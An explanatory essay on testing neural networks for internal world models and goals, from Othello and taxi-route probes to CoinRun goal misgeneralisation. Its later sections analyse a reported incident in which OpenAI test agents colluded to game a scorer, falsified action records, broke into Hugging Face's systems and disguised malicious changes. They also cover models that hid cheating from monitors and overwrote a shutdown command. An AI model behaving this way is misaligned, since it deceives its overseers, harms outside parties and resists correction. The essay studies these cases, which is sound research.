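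Passing the test is evidence of a goal but not of an internal model. A thermostat passes the test for room temperature, and the program that imitated the volunteer passes it for the position of the knot, although the program's rule contains only a reference, a gain and a rate of change. Nothing in the rule predicts what would happen to the knot if the pen moved differently. If an experimenter added a pulley so that pulling left moved the knot right, each of the program's corrections would move the knot further from the dot, much as the chicks drove their food away.

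## Experiments on neural networks and robots

Packard and McGaugh could test each fully trained rat only once, and their anaesthetic blocked the hippocampus's other functions along with the map. Researchers who study a neural network avoid the first problem because they can copy the network and put every copy in exactly the same situation. They avoid the second because they can read all the network's internal activity, change one part of it and run the situation again, although understanding the activity is harder than reading it.

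A network is a stack of layers. Each layer receives a long list of numbers and passes on a new one, and these lists are the network's internal activity. Most of the networks described here are *transformers*, the kind used in language models. A transformer reads a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and computes a list of numbers for each token at each layer. A *linear* probe multiplies each number in a list by a fixed weight and adds the results. A *non-linear* probe is itself a small network, so it may do more of the computation itself than a linear probe does. Researchers can also change the numbers directly or replace them with numbers from a run on a different input, which they call *activation patching*.

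### The Othello board

In the board game Othello, a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer to continue lists of Othello moves. They did not give it the rules or a board, but nearly all the moves it produced were legal.

A non-linear probe could decode what was on each square from the network's activity. The researchers then altered the activity until the probe's output matched a different board, such as one with a disc's colour changed. The network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. This happened even with boards that no legal game could produce, so the predictions can't have come from looking up games in the training data.

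*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the reasoning by retelling a story. You play Othello by an open window, calling out the moves, and a crow outside begins to call out legal moves too. Outside, you find two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches your board. The seeds correspond to what a probe finds. If you swap one seed for the other kind, which is like turning over a disc, and the crow's next call fits the altered grid, you know that the crow uses the seeds.

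Linear probes did badly in the original study, which suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found a simpler explanation in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The probes had looked for black and white discs, but the network, which predicts moves for both players in turn, records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Suppose we write +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. Then

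colour = owner × turn

where +1 means black. A linear probe can only add, and no weighted sum of owner and turn gives the right colour in all four cases. When the researchers asked about "mine" and "yours" instead, linear probes worked well. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts, a simple change along the directions these probes found was enough to alter the predicted moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can read the board even in a network with a single layer.

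The first linear probes therefore failed because the researchers had guessed wrong about how to describe the board. A probe can fail because the information is missing or because the researcher looked for it in the wrong form.

The Othello network meets the definition of an internal model used here better than anything in the animal experiments, because it has a state that carries information about the board, and changing that state changes the moves it predicts. The evidence that it has a goal is much weaker, since it predicts legal moves and doesn't try to win. The interventions change its predictions without showing that it prefers any outcome on the board.

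### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Legal moves can also be easy to produce without a model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine a version of Connect 4 with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time because the columns are rarely full.

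They therefore designed stricter tests and applied them to transformers trained on taxi routes. Their map of Manhattan had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route gave the start, the destination and a list of compass directions, such as north or south-west, and the network learned to predict the next direction. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on a map with slightly altered distances, and another from random walks. On new pairs of places, between 96 and 99 per cent of the routes the networks produced were possible, and 97 per cent of those from the network trained on shortest routes were the shortest. Probes recovered the taxi's current intersection more than 90 per cent of the time.

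Two routes that lead to the same corner and have the same destination can be continued in the same ways. The network trained on random walks treated the continuations alike for only half of the places tested, and the other networks did so for a tenth or less. Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw a map consistent with the routes from the random-walk network. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To test whether a few errors could explain this, they added errors at the same rate to routes from the real map. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan.

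Vafa and colleagues then forced detours by replacing some of each network's turns with the legal turn it rated least likely. When they replaced 1 per cent of turns, the share of valid routes completed by the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99 to 66 per cent. When they replaced 10 per cent, it fell to 6 per cent. The random-walk network did much better, but it completed a valid route only 51 per cent of the time when three-quarters of its turns were replaced. They concluded that all the networks were very far from recovering the street map.

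In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the random-walk network, which had seemed to be a clear case of successful behaviour without a coherent internal model. They could identify 99.6 per cent of the intersections from the network's activity, each with at least 90 per cent accuracy. Given an intersection and a direction, a probe could also recover the next intersection for 89 per cent of the legal moves tested.

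To test whether the network used this map, they edited its record of where the taxi was. At one layer, they subtracted the pattern for the true corner and added the pattern for another corner, also one move from the destination but in a different direction. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the network then made the move that led to the destination from the false position. It never made that move without the edit, and it did so in 8 per cent of cases when they used the patterns of randomly chosen corners instead.

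They also found a *goal compass*, a part of the activity that represents the direction from the taxi to its destination. When they fixed the compass to point north, the taxi went north. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached a distant destination. The map therefore kept working without the part that directed the taxi to its destination.

### Why an accurate map can give impossible routes

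The random-walk network fails because it misidentifies the taxi's location. It has to represent more than 4,500 intersections, but 244 dimensions account for 90 per cent of the variation among their patterns, so the patterns overlap. Normally the pattern for the taxi's actual intersection is by far the strongest. If it weakens, the pattern for another intersection can become the strongest, and the network may output a turn that is legal there but impossible where the taxi is.

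Many of these errors are harmless because corners with the same legal turns have similar patterns. They become more serious when a taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. This is very rare in routes like the training routes, but a series of forced detours easily produces it.

Beckmann and colleagues tested this explanation by strengthening the pattern for the correct corner after each move. This raised success with detours from 63 to 72 per cent in their version of the test, and raised the share of ordinary test rides without an illegal turn from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. This is good evidence that the model fails partly because it loses track of its location, though 28 per cent of the rides with detours still failed. They also checked 146 pairs of routes from the test of matching continuations. In every pair, the activity at the end of both routes identified the correct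 shared corner, even though the model had failed the test on 94 of the pairs.

The networks trained on shortest routes are different. The table gives results from Beckmann and colleagues.

| Training routes | Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | Next intersections recovered | Typical error when steering by the compass | Success with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 23.5% | 26° | 0% |
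| Shortest, with altered distances | 17.1% | 12.2% | 23° | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 18° | 63.1% |

The earlier probes identified the current intersection in more than 90 per cent of examples even in these networks. That figure counts moments on a route, whereas the table counts intersections, so the figure can be high if the probe does well at busy intersections. The networks trained on shortest routes seem to represent direction but little of the map, so Vafa and colleagues' conclusion still looks right for them.

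Before anyone examined the random-walk network's internals, its failures, like a traveller's wrong turn, could be explained by either a bad map or a good map and a mistake about its location. Testing it on more detours alone might never have shown which explanation was right. It can also be a mistake to infer a better map from better performance. Smaller networks trained on random walks handled detours better than the large one, with 78 per cent success, although their maps were about equally good.

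### Putting a model to a new use

The walker could also use a map of the streets to give directions. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test whether networks reuse an internal model in this way. They give a trained network a small amount of further training on a new task whose answers depend only on the state of the world, and then see how it generalises.

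For example, the researchers might label each Othello position 0 or 1 at random, giving the same label to every list of moves that leads to the same position. If the network treats positions as the relevant units, then after learning some of the labels it should give the same answer for two lists that lead to one position. It should also give different answers for different positions often enough. Both measures are necessary, because a network that always answered 0 would do perfectly on the first. They repeat this with many sets of labels to find out which distinctions the network tends to preserve.

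Othello networks tended to group positions that had the same legal next moves, even when the discs were different. This can be consistent with the earlier evidence that they track the whole board, because a network may use the board to work out legal moves, yet rely on the legal moves when it learns something else. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping in the taxi network, which also had an accurate map, and the grouping protected the network from some of its errors.

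Othello networks also differ depending on their training data. In tests published by Vafa and his colleagues in 2024, a network trained on artificial games did well, while one trained on tournament games usually failed to recognise when two openings led to the same position. Standard probes and counts of legal moves had shown little difference between the two networks. Tournament players avoid bad moves, so their games cover far fewer positions, just as shortest routes cover less of a city than random walks do.

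The main example in the 2025 paper comes from astronomy. Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be, and Isaac Newton later explained their orbits with laws that also applied to many other problems. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted them accurately, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. Then they trained it further to predict the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. Its predictions were poor, and the formula they fitted to them looked nothing like Newton's law of gravity. The formula also changed depending on which solar systems they used.

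This is strong evidence that the network has no reusable Newtonian model. It may still have another kind of internal model, because Kepler's rules are enough to predict orbits. Such a model would be adequate for the one purpose it has served, and no one has shown more than that for the model of the Othello board. According to the proofs about general agents, an agent that had to pursue many long-term goals would need a more accurate model.

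### A coin at the end of the level

The same ambiguity affects goals. CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts on the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play it, rewarding it only for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. The trained agent's behaviour therefore fitted two goals equally well: getting the coin and reaching the end of the level.

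When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, dodging enemies as skilfully as before. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and got the same result.

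A third possibility was that the agent was heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and in all 114 cases in which the agent reached it, the agent went straight through and kept going right. This rules out stopping at the wall as the goal. It also suggests that "goal" is slightly too strong a word, because the agent may have no final outcome that it is trying to reach, only a tendency to go right and considerable skill at getting past obstacles. It resembles the overtrained rats that made their usual turn wherever they started, except that the agent can vary its jumps and pauses to keep moving in its usual direction.

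Besides the *actor*, which chooses moves, the network has a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimates were highest when the character was next to the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. The estimates therefore favoured staying at the wall, but the actor left it. Someone who found these estimates inside the network and took them for the agent's goal would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

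Other games gave similar results. In one maze, the researchers rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow line and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so it had learned the colour more than the shape. In another game, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. It trained where chests outnumbered keys two to one, so more keys nearly always meant more reward. When keys outnumbered chests, it made detours to collect keys it could never use.

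The agent missed the coin much less often when only 2 per cent of the training levels had it in a random place, and more variety reduced the misses further. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect them throughout the level. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that keeps learning in the changed levels without further information about rewards, and reports that it pursues the coin correctly. Varied levels help in training, as Amin and Singh's varied mazes help an observer, by breaking up coincidences that would let two goals predict the same actions.

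Langosco and colleagues distinguish a misdirected agent from an incompetent one by comparing two explanations of its path, that it pursues some goal and that it follows an arbitrary rule. In a test on a small grid, they found that a policy that headed for the target's old location was almost certainly goal-directed. A policy that had memorised a path and got lost when it started elsewhere had only a 7 per cent probability of being goal-directed. The method requires a list of possible goals. The researchers could list every square on the grid, but they acknowledge that this becomes impractical in larger environments.

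### A language model on a grid

Unlike a CoinRun agent, a language model usually gets its goal in words. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* studies GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025 for anyone to download and run. The model received a grid drawn in text, showing walls, its own position and a goal square, and chose one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15, and from open floors to mazes.

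The share of the agent's moves that lay on a shortest path fell from 97 per cent on the smallest grids to 79 per cent on the largest, and from 100 per cent on open floors to 67 per cent in mazes. The researchers then reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal, all of which left the difficulty the same. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference, which is consistent with the agent responding to the layout rather than to incidental features such as which corner the goal is in.

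Adding a key to the grid did affect the model's behaviour. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. It made few wrong moves on these grids, but 75 per cent of them were towards the key. In another version, two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model collected that key 67 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the written instruction didn't completely override the model's tendency, learned in training, to approach keys.

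They then looked for a map inside the model by training probes on its activity at the end of the prompt, just before it began to reason in words. The probes predicted whether a given square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Non-linear probes were right about 70 per cent of the time across the grid sizes. On 11×11 grids, their accuracy was 75.7 per cent, compared with 39.1 per cent for linear probes. The decoded maps were blurred, usually marking several neighbouring squares as possible positions for the agent or the goal, and they often missed walls. But the most likely position was on average less than two steps from the true one, even on the largest grids.

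If the model's map is inaccurate, a wrong move may still be sensible given that map. The researchers therefore worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's moves.

| Grid size | Moves that were right on the true grid | Moves that were right on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were right on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9×9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
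| 11×11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13×13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15×15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 57.9 per cent of the model's wrong moves were right according to the decoded map. The researchers take this as evidence that many failures came from a poor representation of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness. They may be right, but some wrong moves would fit the decoded map by chance, because two of the four directions often lead towards the goal on an open floor. The table also shows that the true grid accounts for the model's moves better overall than the decoded map does. We would expect the opposite if the model steered by exactly the decoded map. The researchers attribute this result to having to pick one position each for the agent and the goal from a blurred map. The maps accounted for more moves when several candidate positions were allowed, but partly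 because more candidates make more moves count as right.

The activity also contained some information about later moves. A probe could predict the model's next move 66 per cent of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 42 per cent before. Activity from before the reasoning was more informative about the next five moves as a whole, but the probe still got all five right only 7 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75 to 60 per cent after reasoning. Reasoning seems to replace information about the whole grid with information about what to do next.

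The most important test was activation patching, in which the researchers ran the model on a second grid, with the agent or the goal in a different place, and copied activity from one run into the other. Copying a single layer had no effect at the points where the probes had worked. The model's choices changed only when the researchers copied all the layers at once, and only at the tokens that describe the grid or at the last token before the action.

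Copying every layer at the grid's tokens is almost the same as giving the model the other grid, so it reveals little about how the model uses the map. The researchers call these experiments preliminary and say the causal link remains an open question. The map in the taxi network passed a much stricter test, in which a small change at one layer moved the taxi's apparent position. GPT-OSS-20B also needed a stored map less, because the whole grid was in its prompt and it could consult the description again before each move, much as Brooks's robots consulted the world.

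### Ability and effort

A poor map is one reason an agent might fail at something it is trying to do. Lack of skill is another, and Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate it from lack of effort without looking inside. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and score it as

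(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose an agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two of three blocks, which are 6, 8 and 10 centimetres high. Choosing at random gives an average height of 16 centimetres, and the tallest possible tower is 18. The agent can measure the blocks, but each measurement is unreliable, so even by measuring as well as it can it would average only 17.5 centimetres. If it actually averages 17, it gains 1 centimetre over random choice out of a possible 1.5, and its score is 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. An agent that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it does as well as its ability allows.

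To estimate what an agent could do, the researchers test each skill separately. They record its errors when it finds the height of one block, then simulate an agent that makes errors of that size and picks the two blocks that seem tallest. In other tasks, the agent has to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or build the towers while random errors and passages from Wikipedia interrupt it.

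They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each only once and built a poor pair of towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified tower, but no better than the others when it also had to plan one. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

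The models' ranking stayed roughly the same from task to task and didn't simply follow their skill, so the score seems to measure something other than ability. It is less clear that the score measures how strongly a model pursues the goal, because a model that is poor at combining skills it has separately would also score lower. Everitt and colleagues say that the models nearly always had the right idea about how to approach the tasks, but a model can have the right idea and still be unable to carry it out. Everitt and colleagues also assume that a model tries harder at a short task than at a long one.

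The researchers tested only for the goal in the prompt. A model trained to give short answers may stop measuring because it is pursuing brevity, and a low score for building towers would then reflect that competing goal. The models in the study are now old, and the researchers left out models that reason at length before answering because those models often invented the results of their own actions. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about current systems, though the method could still apply to them.

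### Learning a task from other bodies

None of these experiments changes the agent's body. Gilet and colleagues built a program that stored letters independently of the arm or wheels that would draw them. In *XIRL*, Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021) instead used videos of different bodies doing the same task to train a network to learn what those bodies have in common.

In one simulation, an agent has to push three pieces of debris into a marked zone. Some agents are sticks of different lengths, and another is a round gripper with two arms. The longest stick can sweep up all the debris at once, while the gripper often has to fetch one piece at a time and takes more than twice as long, so copying one agent's movements would not help another. The videos show what happened but not the motor commands.

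The method first trains an encoder φ, a network that turns each video frame into a list of 32 numbers. It works by matching frames between videos:

1. Take a frame from a video of a stick, for example when one piece of debris is in the zone.
2. Find the frame in a video of the gripper whose numbers are most similar.
3. Go back from that frame to the most similar frame in the stick's video.
4. Adjust the encoder so that this round trip ends closer to where it began.

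(In practice, the method uses a weighted average of similar frames instead of a single match, so that small adjustments have a smooth effect.) After many such trips, frames at the same stage of the task have similar numbers, regardless of which body they show or how fast it works. The method doesn't need labelled frames.

The average of the numbers for the last frame of every video serves as the goal, g. The reward in a state s then depends on how far its picture is from that average:

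r(s) = −(1/κ) × ‖φ(s) − g‖²

Here ‖φ(s) − g‖ is the distance between the two lists of numbers, and κ only sets the scale. As the debris gets closer to the zone, the distance should shrink and the reward should rise, so a new agent gets useful feedback long before it finishes the task.

To test whether the reward worked for an unfamiliar body, Zakka and colleagues trained the encoder on three of the four bodies and used it to teach the fourth. They repeated this with each body left out in turn, and their reward generalised to the new body significantly better than rewards from other methods. They also learned a reward from videos of people pushing an object and used it to train a simulated robot arm, but they hadn't yet trained a real robot.

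The encoder that XIRL carries over to new agents measures progress towards a certain kind of picture, so the reward is closest to the score U in the formula for choosing actions. The encoder doesn't model how the world responds to action, such as what will happen if the gripper closes, and each new agent has to learn that by trial and error. The reward becomes an agent's goal only when training uses it to select that agent's actions. Until then it describes the task, and someone could reverse its sign and use the same encoder to train an agent to keep debris out of the zone.

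The method also depends on every video ending in success. If the videos showed Meltzoff's adult, whose hands kept slipping off the dumbbell, their last frames would show the dumbbell intact. XIRL would then reward a robot for leaving it that way, whereas the toddlers pulled it apart. Accidental features could also become part of the goal. If every demonstrator happened to finish in the top corner, the reward might favour that corner, much as the CoinRun agent learned to go right. Using demonstrators with different bodies removes some of these coincidences, because features specific to one body won't match across the videos.

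More recent robot systems share much more than a reward. Google DeepMind reported in September 2025 that its Gemini Robotics 1.5 model could carry out tasks on one robot that its training data had shown only on another. The robots included a humanoid and two different two-armed machines. In December 2025, Simar Kareer and colleagues reported that training on videos of people nearly doubled a robot's performance in situations that only those videos covered. The gain appeared only if the network had already trained on a wide enough range of robots, scenes and tasks. They found that this earlier training also made the network's internal activity depend less on which body the input showed.

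These robots also receive an instruction in words, such as an order to put something in a box. The instruction is the same for every body, so two robots that reach the same outcome may share little more than the instruction. They may also share a way of recognising when the object is in the box, or knowledge of how objects move when pushed. Success on a new robot is compatible with all of these. The experiments on the taxi network suggest how to distinguish these possibilities. A researcher could find the activity that represents where the object should go and change it in the same way on both robots. If both then took the object to the new place by their own different movements, they would share a representation of the outcome. If a similar change to the represented weight of the object led both to adjust their grip suitably, that would be evidence of a shared model.

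## Judging motives from records of AI incidents

Researchers could copy the taxi network, change its record of where the taxi was and watch it turn the wrong way. After an AI incident, investigators usually have only a record of what the system did and wrote. Suppose a doorbell camera has filmed the woman on the canal path on 40 evenings. The film can't show what she would have done if Mill Street had been open, because nobody tested that. If the camera's owner kept only the clips that looked odd, the film can't show what she usually does either. Every clip also fits several goals, such as getting home, reaching the pharmacy or feeding the ducks.

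In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked from a record of this kind in August. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal its answers.

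### What the agents already had

Each agent had to break into a piece of software by exploiting one specified flaw and retrieve a *flag*, a string of text that proves success. According to the instructions, an agent that used any other approach would fail. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are unintentionally impossible.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Within hours they worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks. They didn't simply submit them, because they believed the scorer would read the record of each agent's actions and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had set up no such check, and the flags would have earned full marks.

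This mistake is probably the best evidence about the motive. If the agents had wanted only the answer, they would have had no reason to continue, because they already had it. Their behaviour makes more sense if they wanted to pass and misunderstood the scorer, just as the walker might pass her own street because she wrongly believes roadworks block it. They also kept the same aim while changing methods, trying to swap the target software for an easier version, falsify the records of their actions and interfere with the grading. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work.

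Wijk and colleagues also had an AI model read the records of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour and label every reason each agent seemed to have.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared computing resources or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
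| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

There are 367 labels in total, so a typical agent had three or four reasons. The AI also gave each agent one main reason, which was understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. These two reasons are hard to tell apart, since an agent might read another's record to find out how the scorer had treated it. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the labels in detail, so the split between 60 and 30 is weak evidence, though the argument from the flags doesn't depend on it.

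### Other accounts of the motive

Hugging Face said that the intruders were seeking the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*. OpenAI described the agents' actions as a by-product of trying to solve the tests. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* gives a third version, taken from Fortune and the New York Times, in which the agents attacked to hide that they had cheated.

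These accounts conflict less than they seem to. An agent may want to understand the scorer so that it can hide its cheating, and hide its cheating so that it can pass. A record may not show which of these is the agent's final goal and which are only means to it. MacDermott and colleagues' measure has the same problem. The accounts do differ about whom the agents were trying to fool. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that wrote about falsifying their records always had the automatic scorer in mind, not people.

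The end of the attack doesn't settle which motive the agents had. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, as expected if the agents wanted information about the scorer and lost interest when Hugging Face's systems turned out to offer nothing useful about it. But a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped running at about the same moment early that day, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. To tell the motives apart, an experimenter would have kept the agents running and changed only what they found, as Adams and Dickinson did when they spoiled one food and left the other alone.

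Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors looked at the marking scheme instead. According to Financiarul, they found that an agent unable to solve a task got the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or the scorer caught it cheating. Knox thinks this was probably one cause of the behaviour. It would explain why agents tried to cheat, but not whether they were looking for answers or for the scorer's code.

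### Gaps in the record

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. METR's roughly 1,300 transcripts came almost entirely from agents that used the main message board, so they can't show how the others behaved or how often this model attacks outside systems. OpenAI also chose the dates that the investigation covered and allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so Wijk and colleagues paraphrased the rest. They say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admit that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their findings.

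Agents faked actions or results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent. All the fakes the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but a more skilful fake would have been harder to find.

The investigation's biggest weakness is that it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read the transcripts. Many ran to millions of words or word fragments, and the three investigators had six days at OpenAI. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have detected any. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that one of them half-seriously called the project a "slop-vestigation". They also made mistakes themselves, such as thinking until their third visit that "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a stage of a project, when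 it was an agent's name. They say they are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

The record grew in September, when engineers from the startup Parse and other researchers published nearly a million web links that the agents had created, according to DT Next's *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector*. OpenAI expected its own review of the agents' activity to take months. A civil suit by California alleges that OpenAI admitted more than 80 incidents to investigators but made only 27 public, according to SGGP. If so, generalisations from the published cases rest on a selection of the incidents. None of this overturns METR's judgement about the motive, and in November Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) still repeated METR's finding that the agents had worked together to manipulate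 the scoring.

### Seven hundred copies

The attack involved about 700 agents, but they provide less evidence about any goal they shared than 700 different models would. About 95 per cent were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model, and the rest seem to have been copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Any quirk of the main model would appear in all its copies, so observing them is more like testing one rat hundreds of times than testing hundreds of rats.

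The agents aren't separate tests, because they read each other's messages. About 20 per cent of the agents on the board were involved in the attack when one of them reported a way in, and the share then rose quickly to more than 90 per cent. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work directly or indirectly from a single coordinating agent. Another agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

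Statisticians have a formula for how much information is lost when observations resemble each other. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' decisions, then n agents tell us about as much as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of only 0.1, 700 agents are equivalent to about ten independent ones. With a correlation of 0.01, they are equivalent to about 88. Nobody has measured the correlation for these agents, but how quickly they joined suggests it was high.

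The number still shows that joining wasn't a rare accident for this model in this setting. The order of events also helps distinguish what the copies arrived at alone from what spread among them. Many agents were looking for ways to cheat before they found the message board, so that aim seems to have arisen independently in each of them. Interest in Hugging Face came later and spread through their messages.

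Messages may have changed the agents' goals as well as their methods. Some agents risked failing their own task so that others could learn about the scorer, which is hard to explain if each agent wanted only to pass its own task. But some of these volunteers thought they had already ruined their chances, so their choice reveals little about how much they valued the others' success. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." The agent that first proposed one of these experiments removed its own version shortly before submitting its work because it thought the risk to its task was too high.

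### When written reasoning is evidence

Viewers of the rubber-band video saw only the volunteer's behaviour, and most misjudged the goal. METR also had each agent's *chain of thought*, the text a model writes while working out what to do. If the model needs this text to find its next step, as most people need paper for long division, the text must contain some of what determines that step. Otherwise, the text may leave out what determined the step.

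*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which researchers slipped hints about the right answer into test questions. Models frequently switched to the hinted answer but mentioned the hint in their reasoning in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down. But Google DeepMind researchers reported in 2025 that models found it much harder to hide what they were doing when they needed written reasoning to complete a task.

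Training can also make a model's written reasoning misleading. When OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing about cheating, it kept cheating but learned not to mention it. The most direct check is to edit the reasoning partway through and see whether the action changes. This is an intervention like the one on the taxi network.

By these standards, the agents' reasoning is fairly good evidence of what they were trying to do. The attack took days of complicated work, and OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought. The agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions, but Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to falsify its reasoning, perhaps because the agents didn't expect the scorer to read it.

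The same text is weaker evidence of what the agents were *not* trying to do. They seldom wrote about deceiving people, yet some submitted malicious changes to Hugging Face with harmless-sounding descriptions. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary of one of these cases didn't make the deception clear. A probe of the main model's internal activity might have provided a separate check, but Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the model.

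### Chimpanzees and scheming

Summerfield and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, think researchers have been too quick to see motives in what AI systems do. They compare research on *scheming* (covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people don't want a system to have) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned 132 signs, signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, but nobody had worked out how often such apt pairs would turn up by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting his signs without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" had 16 signs and consisted of repeated requests for an orange.

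Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in work on scheming, including reliance on anecdotes, missing controls, unclear theories and exaggerated language. In one well-known anecdote, GPT-4 pretended to be blind while trying to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit, but a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. In another study, models gave wrong answers on purpose after researchers told them to, which may show only that models follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues also suggest retelling alarming experiments with a dull story. For example, a model with orders to recommend one dessert may waver after learning that another is better, and nobody would consider that a threat to humanity.

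The best reply is that a warning doesn't require an estimate of frequency. The researchers who got a simulated stock trader to lie to its manager about insider trading called their result an existence proof and drew no conclusion about how often this would happen in practice. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but knowing that a model can lie doesn't tell us why it did. Summerfield and colleagues want better experiments because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

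Some of their criticisms don't apply to the Hugging Face incident. Nobody had written a story in which breaking into another company was the obvious next move, and agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose crimes on stage don't predict what he will do at home, but the company in this incident was real. Other criticisms still apply. The impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating, and the agents prompted each other much as the trainers had prompted Nim. David Rein, a METR employee who didn't work on the investigation, wrote of a "complex mini-society of AIs", according to Mother Jones. That description may prove useful, but an agent that writes "sacrifice" may mean only that it will end its run early.

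### Running the shutdown test again

Summerfield and colleagues question the claim that models resist being switched off. In an experiment by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risky AI behaviour, models worked through a series of maths problems until they received a warning that the computer would shut down. Some overwrote the shutdown command, even when instructed to allow it. Self-preservation could explain this, but a model whose only goal was to finish the problems would do the same, since it couldn't finish them on a computer that was off.

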